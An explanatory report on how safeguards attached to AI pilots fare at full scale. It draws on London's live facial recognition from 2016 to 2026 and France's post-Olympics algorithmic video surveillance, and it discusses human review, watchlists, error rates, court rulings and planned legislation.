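# Whether safeguards attached to AI pilots survive full-scale operation

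## What pilots promise and how to tell whether the promise was kept

A pilot, or trial, is a use of a system that its operator presents as temporary or limited, and as a way to inform a decision on wider use. Police forces have piloted facial recognition, welfare agencies have piloted models that pick out claims for fraud checks, and car companies have tested driverless taxis in part of a city before offering them citywide. AI developers do something similar when they give a new language model to a small group first. Full-scale operation, which may follow a pilot, is routine use with no planned end across the whole population, territory or customer base that the operator had in mind.

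Pilots usually come with conditions. A police force may promise to search only for people suspected of serious crimes, or a welfare agency may promise that an official will look at every claim the model flags. Conditions meant to prevent or limit harm are safeguards. They help persuade a legislature, a regulator or a sceptical public to allow a pilot, and people who accept the pilot may reasonably assume that the safeguards will remain as the system grows. Sometimes they do, but checking takes some care because a safeguard can lose most of its effect without anyone repealing it.

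### Why organisations run pilots

The Australian Treasury's guide for civil servants, *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025), gives four reasons to run a pilot: to understand how a policy works in practice, to find early evidence of results, to test whether the policy is feasible, and to decide whether to expand it. In *Trying It Out*, a review for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) described pilots as insurance against expensive failures and argued that a pilot that exposes a bad policy has succeeded.

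Jowell wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous evaluations that report while the policy can still change. But British civil servants and ministers told the review about "pilots" of policies that the government had already settled, and the review noted that a pilot can also be a way to put off an awkward decision. Some governments did not wait for the results. In Glasgow and Fife, Scotland piloted a new sentence for drug-using offenders that combined treatment with mandatory drug tests. It began a phased national roll-out in September 2001, based on interim findings and partly under political pressure. The full evaluation came out in 2002.

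The term has not become more precise since. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in *Testing and piloting services* (2021) that "piloting" had come to mean many different things across government. PIRU, a British policy research unit, lists among its uses getting local change started early and showing other places how to carry out a policy. Neither use requires that the decision on the policy still be open. A definition based on how the operator presents the project covers all these uses. Jowell's stricter definition would exclude pilots whose outcome was never in doubt. They are worth including because their safeguards may have been intended more to win acceptance than to help anyone learn.

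Governments now usually begin adopting AI through pilots. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) recommended a "Scan > Pilot > Scale" approach, with quick procurement for pilots, robust evaluation, published results, and controls that increase with the size of the investment. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme*, a June 2026 review by Britain's Government Digital Service, found that departments could run pilots well, but that expanding them was slow and costly because teams struggled to show value early and ran into procurement rules and data that was not ready. In the United States, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in 2025. Of those whose status was known, nearly 60% were still in a pilot or an earlier stage, so decisions about wider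 use are still to come for a large share of government AI.

### Working and being useful

A system can do its task well and still not be worth having. In *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, a study of European police trials, Yeung and Li use "functional performance" to mean how well a system does its task, for example how often its matches or predictions are right. They use "operational effectiveness" to mean whether doing the task achieves the purpose that justified the system.

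Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a model is useful. Suppose a model flags benefit claims for checking, and eight in ten flagged claims contain errors. If caseworkers would have caught the same claims anyway, the model has added nothing, and if the checks cost more than they recover, it has lost money. Detecting either problem requires comparing the results with what would have happened without the model, which is harder and slower than measuring accuracy. Jowell calls a pilot that makes this comparison an impact pilot, and one that works out the practicalities of delivery a process pilot. An operator that has run only a process pilot, or has measured only accuracy, may still announce that the system "works", and the public may take this to mean that the system is useful, which nobody has tested.

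Yeung and Li argue that testers should state a test's purpose and its threshold for success before it starts. Otherwise almost any result can pass for a good one. Test conditions also matter. Yeung and Li cite as a warning Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Most pilots involve no such deceit, but a pilot may still get more attention than the routine service will. Some of this is by design, as the Australian Treasury expects pilots to need a larger share of their budget for monitoring and evaluation than programmes normally set aside.

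### The main kinds of safeguard

Most of the conditions that operators attach to AI pilots fall into six groups.

- Scope limits restrict what a system may do, where, or to whom. Example: a city lets its street cameras count pedestrians but not identify them.
- Human review requires a person to examine the system's output before anyone acts on it. Example: a caseworker reads the file before the agency stops a payment.
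- Evaluation commitments are promises to measure stated effects, and usually to publish the result. Example: a hospital undertakes to report how many tumours its software missed.
- End dates fix the day on which the use stops. The firmest kind is a sunset clause, a legal provision that ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Example: a law lets border officers use a risk score for three years.
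- Notice tells people that they are dealing with the system. Example: a sign at the station entrance says that the cameras inside match faces.
- Routes of appeal let people contest a result. Example: a claimant can ask a second official to look at the decision again.

US federal rules for AI get stricter as a system reaches more people. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, and offer human review and appeal where appropriate. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people get notice and a choice about taking part when possible, and the agency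 still follows the minimum practices where practicable.

Elsewhere, operators make their larger promises before the pilot because they need permission to begin. When they move to full scale, they have to keep those safeguards, while operators that started with lighter ones have to add more.

### Four questions for each promise

Finding out what became of a safeguard means asking what the operator promised, what form the promise took, what happened when use widened, and who could enforce the promise.

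The exact wording of a promise matters because "a human will be involved" could describe an official who reads the evidence and can overrule the system, or one who just clicks "confirm". Promises may appear in a law, a contract, an internal policy or a public statement, and these differ a good deal in strength. A court can hold an agency to a statute. Usually only the parties can enforce a contract, so it is of little help to an outsider whom the system has flagged. An organisation can rewrite its own policy, and a public statement may bind nobody, though journalists can quote it back to the organisation.

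The EU's AI Act is an example of the legal form. According to Yeung and Li, it requires a public authority to approve a plan before anyone tests certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Legal protection may not be immediate, however. The Act, amended in 2026, will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

At wider use, the operator may have kept the safeguard, weakened it, dropped it, strengthened it or replaced it with another that addresses the same harm. It can be hard to find out which happened, as the binding policy for American agencies shows. Under that policy, OMB can ask for records, and an agency must stop a high-impact use that does not comply. But the agency's own chief AI officer may waive a requirement after a written risk assessment and with a report to OMB. Brookings found that more than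 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about protective measures.

That figure means an outsider could not have checked most of these uses in full, which makes their safeguards hard to enforce. It does not prove that agencies skipped the safeguards. An agency may test a system properly and then leave a box on the form empty, and agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices.

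### Erosion, justified relaxation and old flaws

An organization can weaken a safeguard without breaking its promise. Suppose a hospital has a radiologist look at every scan that its software has cleared. After two years and many thousands of scans, the radiologists have found nothing that the software missed, so the hospital moves to spot checks. This is justified relaxation, which means loosening a safeguard because evidence shows that it is no longer needed or that something better has replaced it. Erosion is the weakening or loss of a safeguard without such evidence. The same change would be erosion if the hospital made it because radiologists are expensive and nobody had looked at what they were catching.

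Now suppose that the radiologists saw the software's verdict before they saw the scan, had thirty seconds for each, and agreed every time. Their check may never have worked, even in the pilot. Ending it would then take away very little protection, and the right criticism is of the pilot's design. It would be a mistake to blame expansion for a fault that was there on the first day. (It would also be a mistake for the hospital to cite two years of agreement as evidence that the check was unnecessary.)

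Public bodies often drop precautions because of their cost, and some of those decisions are wise. Calling a change "erosion" means only that the operator had no evidence that the protection was unnecessary. The change may still have been lawful, or even right. The harder disputes are about what counts as evidence. Results from one town with a well-staffed team may be a poor guide to a whole country, so evidence for relaxing a safeguard should come from conditions close to those of wider use.

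Safeguards can also fail because the system is put to a new use. Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond those first announced, as when a city installs cameras to manage traffic and later uses them to track protesters. Calling a change function creep criticizes it as much as it describes it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. On this account, people use the label to point out that a series of small extensions has produced a different kind of system, which needs its own debate. People often dispute whether that has happened, so it helps to write down the announced purpose and the later one side by side. The new use may breach a scope limit in the first announcement, but if the announcement set no limit, the operator may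 not have broken a promise.

### How scale changes a safeguard that nobody has changed

Some safeguards weaken although the rules stay word for word the same. A few invented numbers show how.

Suppose a face-matching system gives a false alert, reporting a match where there is none, for one in every 100,000 people it scans. On average, a pilot that scans 100,000 people would produce one false alert, and a national system that scans 10 million would produce 100. The operator could truthfully say that the error rate had not changed, even though 100 people, rather than one, would have to explain themselves to the police.

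The pilot might not have produced even that one false alert. If errors are independent, the chance of seeing none among 100,000 people is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%.

Where the system is used also matters. If one passer-by in 10,000 in the pilot area was on the police's list, and the system caught all of them, 100,000 scans might produce 10 correct alerts and one false one. Wider use takes in quieter places, where the share of people on the list might fall to one in a million. Ten million scans would then produce 10 correct alerts and 100 false ones. An officer who learned to trust the alerts during the pilot would now be wrong ten times out of eleven.

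Staff time also limits human review. Suppose a reviewer can check 50 cases in an eight-hour day, and the number of cases rises twentyfold while the operator doubles the staff.

| | Pilot | Full-scale operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 100 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers | 2 | 4 |
| Cases per reviewer | 50 | 500 |
| Time per case | 9 min 36 s | about 58 s |

Each reviewer has ten times as many cases, so each case gets a tenth of the time. At their old pace, the four reviewers would clear 200 cases a day and leave 1,800 waiting, and clearing them all would take 40 reviewers. The rule that a person checks every case can hold in both columns, but in the second that person has less than a minute to open the file, understand it and disagree with the system. (How well people catch a system's errors when they do have time is a separate problem.) The Australian Treasury's guide has officials ask, before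 they expand a pilot, whether the necessary workforce will be available, which matters a great deal for human review.

Political scientists call this sort of change policy drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, describe policies whose effects shift because circumstances change while the formal rules stay the same. In one of their examples, which is close to the table above, a regulator becomes less effective when the number of inspectors fails to keep up with population growth. Drift can come from neglect, but it can also suit somebody, and Galvin and Hacker point out that blocking an update attracts less notice than openly changing a rule. An operator that finds human review too expensive can leave the requirement in place and not hire more reviewers.

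A safeguard that drifts in this way counts as weakened, even if the written rules haven't changed, and as eroded if nobody has shown that the lost minutes were unnecessary. The wording of the original promise can make this less likely. Legislators can protect a benefit from inflation by indexing it to prices, so that it rises without a new vote. An operator could do the same with human review by promising one reviewer for every 50 cases a day, so that the number of reviewers has to grow with the caseload.

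## Live facial recognition in London, 2016 to 2026

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition from 2016 to 2019 and began using it routinely in January 2020. Its cameras scanned about 18,000 faces across all the trials, and about 3.1 million in the year to September 2025. Despite this growth, officers now seem to stop fewer people by mistake in a year than they did in the trials. The limits on whom the police look for, and where, have a more mixed record.

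### From watchlist to police stop

An operation starts with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software turns each photograph into a face template, a set of numbers that describes the features of the face. Cameras, usually on a van, film people walking past, and the software makes a template for each of them too.

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a case about the Met's rules, describes how the system works. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold the Met set in advance, the system sends an alert. A specially trained officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether they seem to show the same person and whether to approach. If there is no alert, the system deletes the passer-by's template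 at once and blurs the face on the operator's screen. The Met normally deletes the video within 31 days and the watchlist within 24 hours.

The threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. If the Met raises it, the system picks out fewer innocent people, but more of the people on the watchlist will walk past unnoticed. (The score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.64 does not mean that an alert has a 64% chance of being right.)

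The length of the watchlist also matters, because each extra name is another chance to mistake a passer-by for someone else. In tests for the Met in 2023, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, found one false match for every 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one for every 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Both rates equal about one mistake per 60 million comparisons, so the longer list produced more false matches because the software made ten times as many comparisons, not because it was less accurate on each one.

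### Ten trials and two evaluations

The Met held ten operational trials at sites including the Notting Hill Carnival, a Remembrance Sunday parade and the town centres of Stratford and Romford. "Operational" meant that the watchlists contained people the police were actually looking for. According to Yeung and Li, the cameras scanned about 18,260 faces, and officers approached someone after an alert 27 times. They had the right person ten times and made nine arrests.

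In one of the other 17 encounters, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform who was out with his mother. They led him by the wrists into a side street before finding that the alert was wrong.

The watchlists grew from around 250 people to more than 2,000, and most of the arrests came in the last few trials, when the lists were longest. The NPL, which evaluated the trials for the Met, thought the longer lists were a main reason. It concluded that live facial recognition was a valuable tool for the police.

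A second evaluation, Fussey and Murray's *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2* (2019), was much more critical. Researchers from the University of Essex observed the last six trials, partly from inside the control rooms. They criticised the Met for telling the public too little, failing to consult local people and possibly violating privacy. Officers judged 26 matches credible enough to act on, but identity checks confirmed only eight. Officers often seemed to presume that they should step in when they received an alert.

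The two evaluations are largely compatible because they asked different questions. The NPL mainly asked whether the system helped officers find wanted people, and it sometimes did. The Essex researchers asked whether the police were using it lawfully and whether officers checked its results properly, and they found serious weaknesses. Their evidence on officer review is particularly useful because they watched officers make the decisions.

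Neither evaluation could measure how many wanted people the system had missed, because the watchlists held real suspects and nobody knew which of them had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. A trial at a Berlin railway station avoided this problem by putting volunteers on the watchlist and giving them transmitters, so the testers knew when each one passed. In London the police also had to guess the ethnicity of the people who set off alerts, which made it hard to check the software for racial bias. Ten correct matches were little evidence on which to base permanent use across a city of nine million.

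### The Ethics Panel's conditions

The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises City Hall, had followed the trials. Early on, it called on the Met to publish its view of the law before holding more trials, MayorWatch reported in *Met urged to set out legal basis for facial recognition technology*.

In May 2019 the panel published its final report. London City Hall, in *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019), announced five conditions for any further use:

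- The benefits to public safety outweigh any public distrust that the technology may cause.
- Evidence shows that it will not create gender or racial bias in policing.
- The police assess each deployment and authorise it as necessary and proportionate for a specific purpose.
- Operators have training in the risks and know that they are accountable.
- The Met and the Mayor's policing office draw up strict guidelines.

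The panel said the ethical issues "do not amount to reasons not to use LFR [live facial recognition] at all" (Walawalkar, 2019, *Facial Recognition Must Not Create Gender Or Racial Bias*). But it advised against more trials until the Met had reviewed two independent evaluations and was confident of meeting the conditions (Police Professional, *New framework sets out conditions for facial recognition deployment*).

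The Met welcomed the report in a statement, which the newspaper Parikiaki reprinted in *London Policing Ethics Panel final report* (2019). The Met said that it had used the cameras openly, with posters and leaflets, and that the last watchlists had held only people wanted for violence-related offences. It began routine use eight months after the panel's report.

The Met eventually produced good evidence on bias. The NPL's 2023 tests found no statistically significant differences in error rates by gender or race at the threshold then in use. But the panel had asked for this evidence before routine use began, and the tests came more than three years after. The panel could only advise, so it could not make the Met wait.

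### What the Bridges ruling required

Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner backed by the rights group Liberty, took South Wales Police to court over similar trials. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The Court of Appeal accepted that the police had a general power to use live facial recognition. Its main objection was that the force's rules left too much to individual officers. The rules did not clearly define who could go on a watchlist (one category was "other persons where intelligence is required") and included no criteria for choosing a location. The court also found that the force had assessed the privacy risks inadequately and had failed in its equality duties, because it relied on the developer's unsupported assurance that the software's training data were diverse.

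The judges called one safeguard "crucial": the automatic and almost instant deletion of data on people who do not match. They left the police to write the other rules.

Bridges lost on one point. The judges thought that the intrusion on him personally was negligible, and that it did not become weightier because many other people had experienced the same thing. Holgate and Farbey later summed this up as "judgment not multiplication". On that reasoning, scanning a hundred times as many people does not make the scanning any harder to justify to each of them. The law gave the police a reason to write clearer rules, but it set no numerical limit on how many faces they could scan.

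### Shaun Thompson and the policy of September 2024

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence, walked past the cameras near London Bridge. The system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist because he was wanted for breach of bail. The brother was suspected of a serious assault on Thompson.

Officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He eventually satisfied them with a picture of his passport on his phone. The officers carried out a human check and noticed the problem, but Thompson had to resolve it.

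Three weeks later the Met decided to review its policy. In May Thompson sued, together with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met conceded that parts of the old policy were unclear and could seem more permissive than intended, and it later paid Thompson a settlement. It said operational experience had prompted the review, and the decision did come before the lawsuit. Still, the timing makes it likely that the stop and the threat of litigation had some influence.

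The new policy took effect on 11 September 2024 and allows live facial recognition in three "use cases":

- At hotspots. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rise in crime, is in the top quarter for that part of London. Officers can also set up where they expect to find missing people.
- In security operations, which protect critical infrastructure or a public event. For an event, the Met must have intelligence of a likely threat to public safety.
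- On specific intelligence that a person who qualifies for the watchlist is likely to be at a certain place.

In every use case, a senior officer has to decide that the operation is proportionate and that no less intrusive method would do. Under the policy, an operation is also harder to justify if it affects more people. The Met's own rules therefore go some way towards multiplying the intrusion by the number of people affected, which the Court of Appeal declined to do.

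### What the High Court decided in April 2026

Thompson and Carlo changed their claim to challenge the new policy, and lost. Holgate and Farbey ruled that the policy gave people an adequate idea of when and where the police might use the cameras, and left officers no room for arbitrary decisions. In their view, its three use cases, rules for watchlists and proportionality test made it very different from the Welsh rules, which had gaps.

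The ruling left several questions open. The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use the technology and did not argue that its use was disproportionate, so the judges did not rule on proportionality. They also did not decide whether it was effective policing. They thought the argument about racial discrimination was too thin to assess, and they declined to speculate about permanent cameras or a link to London's ordinary CCTV.

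The judges also did not rule on how officers were applying the policy. The claimants pointed to Met records in which some watchlists for different places had exactly the same number of names, and asked the court to infer that the police were reusing them. The judges agreed that this was possible but could not reach a conclusion because the claimants had not properly pleaded the point. If officers do use one list of 15,000 people in different places, the rule that a watchlist should fit its location restricts them much less than it appears to.

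According to the NPL figures quoted in the judgment, the risk of a false alert for innocent passers-by rises in proportion to the length of the watchlist. This casts doubt on the judges' argument that, if a watchlist can be used to find some people, adding more names makes no difference to the intrusion on passers-by. The argument does hold for the scan, which happens however many names are on the list.

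The judgment stands as of early December 2026. No appeal ruling seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether the claimants have sought to appeal.

### Ten false alerts in 3.1 million faces

In the year to September 2025, the Met counted 203 deployments, about 3.1 million scanned faces and 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. The average deployment scanned about 15,000 people, nearly as many as all ten trials combined.

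The ten false alerts amount to an error rate of about one in 310,000 faces (0.0003%) or about one in 208 alerts (0.5%). The second rate is about 1,500 times higher because only about one face in 1,500 triggers an alert.

Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per face is the risk that a person who walks past will set off a false alert. The rate per alert is the share of alerts that are false, which is what an officer needs to know when deciding how far to trust one. A force that wants to reassure the public will naturally prefer the rate per face, because it is smaller.

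By either measure, the system had improved:

| Period | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 33,435 | 2.1% |
| Year to September 2025 | about 310,000 | 0.5% |

The fall in false alerts is unlikely to be due to chance. In the first months of the new policy, from 11 September to the end of 2024, none of the system's 453 alerts was false. If 2.1% of alerts had still been false, and errors were independent, the probability of having none would have been less than one in 10,000. The most likely cause is that the Met raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, although locations and watchlists also varied.

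In the trials, officers approached the wrong person about once for every 1,100 faces scanned. At that rate, scanning 3.1 million faces in a year would have led to nearly 2,900 mistaken encounters. The actual number cannot have been much above ten, fewer than the 17 in the trials.

Missed suspects go unseen, so nobody outside the Met can tell how many wanted people the system has failed to flag because of the higher threshold. When officers do not stop the person who set off an alert, they may never learn whether the alert was right, a gap that Yeung and Li noted in the trial data.

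A correct alert can also lead to a stop that turns up nothing. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders at that year's Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions. The other 79 stops do not count as errors, because the system had identified the people correctly. Checking on registered offenders may well be worthwhile, but it differs from finding wanted people, and error rates don't measure whether it is justified.

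### Fixed cameras, protests and phones

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met piloted fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. It ran 24 operations, scanned more than 470,000 people and made 173 arrests, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned, compared with about one for every 2,000 in the earlier trials, which used much shorter watchlists.

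The Met called the Croydon scheme a pilot, while Holgate and Farbey cited it as an example of a permanent camera system. Both descriptions have some merit. Because the equipment stays in place, each further operation is easier to arrange.

The Met has planned wider use of live facial recognition in the West End, London's main shopping and theatre district, and has used it at a protest for the first time. In June 2026 its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail unless it kept pace with criminals' use of technology, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

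The 2024 policy does not forbid use at protests, but it requires the officer who authorises an operation to consider whether the cameras would deter people from a lawful demonstration. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that took part in the court case, wanted police to meet a higher standard of justification at protests. Carlo told the court that she had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the Met had announced that it would use the cameras there. The Met's published figures cannot capture this effect, because no police statistics count the people who stay at home.

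In November 2026 the Met began a six-month trial of facial recognition on the mobile devices of 100 officers, as Privacy International (2026) reported. Officers can use the devices to identify one particular person, whereas a van searches a crowd for people on a list. The 2024 policy covers dedicated camera systems that search for people on a watchlist, so its rules on hotspots and watchlists do not obviously fit the phones, and the Met will need other safeguards. The van's good record on false alerts is weak evidence of how phones will perform, since the pictures, the database and the officer's reasons for checking may all differ.

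### Did the Croydon cameras reduce crime?

The Met reported that crime in the Croydon pilot area was 10.5% lower than in the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls were down 21%. The Home Office repeated both figures when it announced plans for new laws.

A comparison with the previous year cannot establish that the cameras caused these results, and the Home Office gave no figures for a similar area without cameras. Suppose, hypothetically, that crime in comparable town centres fell by 8% over the same period. The cameras could then account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of the fall in Croydon. If crime elsewhere had fallen by 12%, Croydon would have done worse than average.

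Other explanations are possible. Police often single out areas after an unusually bad year, when some improvement is likely even if nothing is done. Extra officers came with the cameras and may have deterred people regardless of the software. Some offenders may have moved a few streets away. The Met also ran only about one operation a week, so any large effect would have had to last well beyond the hours when the cameras were in use.

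The 173 arrests may have reduced crime, particularly if some of those arrested were prolific offenders. To find out, the Met could install cameras in a randomly chosen subset of several similar areas and compare crime across all of them over a longer period, including in neighbouring streets. Even a comparison with a few well-matched town centres would be better than a single before-and-after figure. Evaluators of the Welsh trials looked for an effect on crime prevention in 2018 but could not quantify one.

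After ten years, there is good evidence that live facial recognition finds wanted people, but little evidence that it reduces crime. The arrests have value on their own, but the claim that it reduces crime is the best argument for putting cameras in many more places.

### Which safeguards held

**Watchlists.** This limit has loosened a great deal. The longest list in the trials had 2,401 people on it. In the 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the average list had 15,537, and a typical deployment found about nine of them. The last trials were limited to violence-related offences, but the present policy also covers theft, drugs, fraud, criminal damage and immigration offences if they are among the main problems at the hotspot. The rules about who qualifies are now much clearer, and the higher threshold has more than offset the extra false alerts that longer lists would cause.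 But lower error rates cannot show that scanning thousands of people to find a shoplifter is proportionate, and in that respect the change looks like erosion of the safeguard.

The written rules are stronger than in the trials, and there are far more deployments. The Met and the claimants dispute how much the rules restrict where police can deploy. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who worked for the claimants, first estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of the Met's area. The Met objected that he had included back gardens and the Thames. Utley then counted only roads and paths and got 62%. The Met's own figure was 7.6%.

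Part of this gap arises because the two sides used different denominators. The Met measured usable public space in hotspots as a share of London's total area, including houses and rivers, while Utley's second figure was a share of the roads. The share of roads is more informative for someone who wants to know where they might encounter the cameras. The two sides also disagreed about how much of London counts as a hotspot. The court refused to admit Utley's reports because a policy that covers most of a city can still be lawful. That may be legally correct, but it means nobody has settled how restrictive this safeguard is.

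The Met has raised the threshold for a facial recognition match from 0.6 to 0.64, and false alerts have become much rarer. This is the clearest success in the London case. But the Met chose the threshold and can change it, since neither court set a number.

**Officer review.** The Met still requires officers to review alerts. Under its policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention, and officers should make further enquiries. The policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person after looking at the images, which is close to the presumption that worried the Essex researchers. Between January and 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and in four of them the police did not engage with the person. Officers therefore caught at most a third of the software's mistakes by checking the images. Twelve cases are too few for a firm conclusion,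 but most of the improvement since the trials must have come from the software and its settings. If the Met lowered the threshold again, officers might not catch many of the extra errors.

The Met has also kept the deletion of unmatched templates, and the claimants did not dispute it. This safeguard depends least on anyone's diligence, because the system deletes the templates automatically, however many people it scans. It also has the support of the Court of Appeal. The Met would probably find it harder to weaken than any of the other safeguards.

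The Met now gives the public more notice of its deployments and publishes more about their results. It put nothing about the trials on its website until July 2018, after five had taken place. It now publishes its policy, impact assessments and deployment records, and normally announces operations in advance. But notice is of limited use to people who cannot avoid the cameras. During the Romford trial, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he had covered his face. Carlo says she saw officers stop people with covered faces as late as February 2024, and that one officer called covering the face suspicious. She is a campaigner and the court did not admit this evidence, but it fits what the Essex researchers saw. The Met has yet to publish a sound study of whether the technology reduces crime.

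### The plan for a statute

The police justify the system by pointing to the arrests, the small number of false alerts and the deletion of nearly everyone's data within moments. Critics reply that arrests alone do not justify searching millions of innocent people. In June 2026 a group of digital rights organisations sent the Home Office what they regarded as the "minimum, necessary" protections, as Computer Weekly reported in *Civil society* (2026). The critics' argument about false alerts is weaker than it was in 2019, but their argument about scope is stronger because the Met has kept finding new uses under rules that it writes itself.

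The government now accepts that the rules are too scattered. After a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, it announced on 4 November that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and a single independent body to oversee them. This body would help draw up a binding code of practice and, in extreme cases, could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government also wants independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

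If Parliament puts the main limits in a statute, the Met will no longer be able to loosen them by rewriting its own policy. An oversight body could also examine what the High Court did not, such as whether officers reuse watchlists. Existing outside checks have had limited force. In August 2026 the privacy regulator was still urging police forces to follow its recommendations on facial recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

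How far the planned rule restricts police depends largely on wording that does not exist yet. The Home Office says police will be able to use the technology only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". With 15,000 people on a watchlist, that could be true of almost any busy street in London. A rule that required officers to have specific reasons to expect particular people would restrict them far more, and would probably rule out many of the hotspot operations they carry out today.

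William Webster, the commissioner who monitors police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which rules would be in the statute and which only in the code, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is meant to settle these questions. It had already put £11 million into tripling the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales.

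## Algorithmic video surveillance in France after the 2024 Olympics

France wrote the conditions for its pilot into law before any camera went live. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics let the police, transport operators and towns run software on live video from public cameras, under a long list of restrictions, until 31 March 2025. That authority lapsed on schedule, but Parliament has since renewed it twice and now allows the software to be used in more kinds of places, and for longer at a time, than during the Games.

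### What the software does

The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, so nobody is watching most of the feeds. The software is meant to show them where to look. It searches the video for situations such as a bag left on a platform or a person on the tracks. Unlike London's facial recognition cameras, it is not designed to identify people.

*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation that Parliament ordered to assess the pilot, describes how the software was trained and used. Suppliers first trained the algorithms on short video clips labelled with what happened in them. Before an event, staff drew a zone on each camera's picture and set a threshold, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. If the software found a match, it showed the operator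 the camera, the time and the type of event detected.

The screen did not mark what had set off an alert, so the operator had to find it. SNCF preferred this because it wanted staff to judge the picture for themselves, while RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked a marker. The software did not learn from the video it analysed during the pilot, so any improvement had to come from better settings and camera positions and more practice.

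### What the 2023 law required

An August 2023 decree listed eight types of event the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires.

Operators could use algorithmic video surveillance only to protect sports, leisure or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including on the transport that served them. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. The law banned facial recognition and any other biometric identification. It required people to stay in control of the system, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about anyone. The public had to receive notice in most cases. The government had to give Parliament an evaluation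 three months before the pilot's end date.

The Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), a coalition of rights groups, asked France's constitutional court to strike the provision down as mass surveillance. The court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), upheld it with the reservation that a prefect must end an authorisation at once if the reasons for it no longer hold.

The law that permitted the pilot also restrained some operators. Cities such as Nice and Marseille had bought similar software before 2023, when its legality was doubtful. According to *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024), a notice from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, real-time use in public space outside the pilot is in principle illegal unless the purpose is purely statistical. SNCF and RATP cancelled tests they had planned for 2024 under a European programme,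 partly because that software could search for a person by the colour of their clothes. But the committee also heard that some local authorities were still using unlawful systems.

### Eight functions, very different results

Four organisations took part: the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes. They used the software at about 30 events and 70 places, on some 800 cameras, and the software contracts cost about €880,000. RATP's figures for the Olympics show the general pattern:

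| Type of event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that mattered in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Overcrowding | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Total | 1,569 | 516 | 14 |

About three alerts in four were correct, but only about one in 150 was worth passing to the security control room. A correct alert might show a maintenance worker who was allowed on the tracks. At other times, staff on the spot were already dealing with the problem.

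Detecting people in forbidden zones was the most useful function. SNCF counted 660 correct alerts and 233 false ones, and all three of its interventions during the Olympics followed such alerts. People tend to walk onto tracks at night and where no staff are around, so an alert could give the operator new information. Many mistakes occurred because the camera image is flat, so a person standing on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the rails. Wrong-way detection also worked well. The Paris police recorded 21 alerts at the Paralympics, none of them false.

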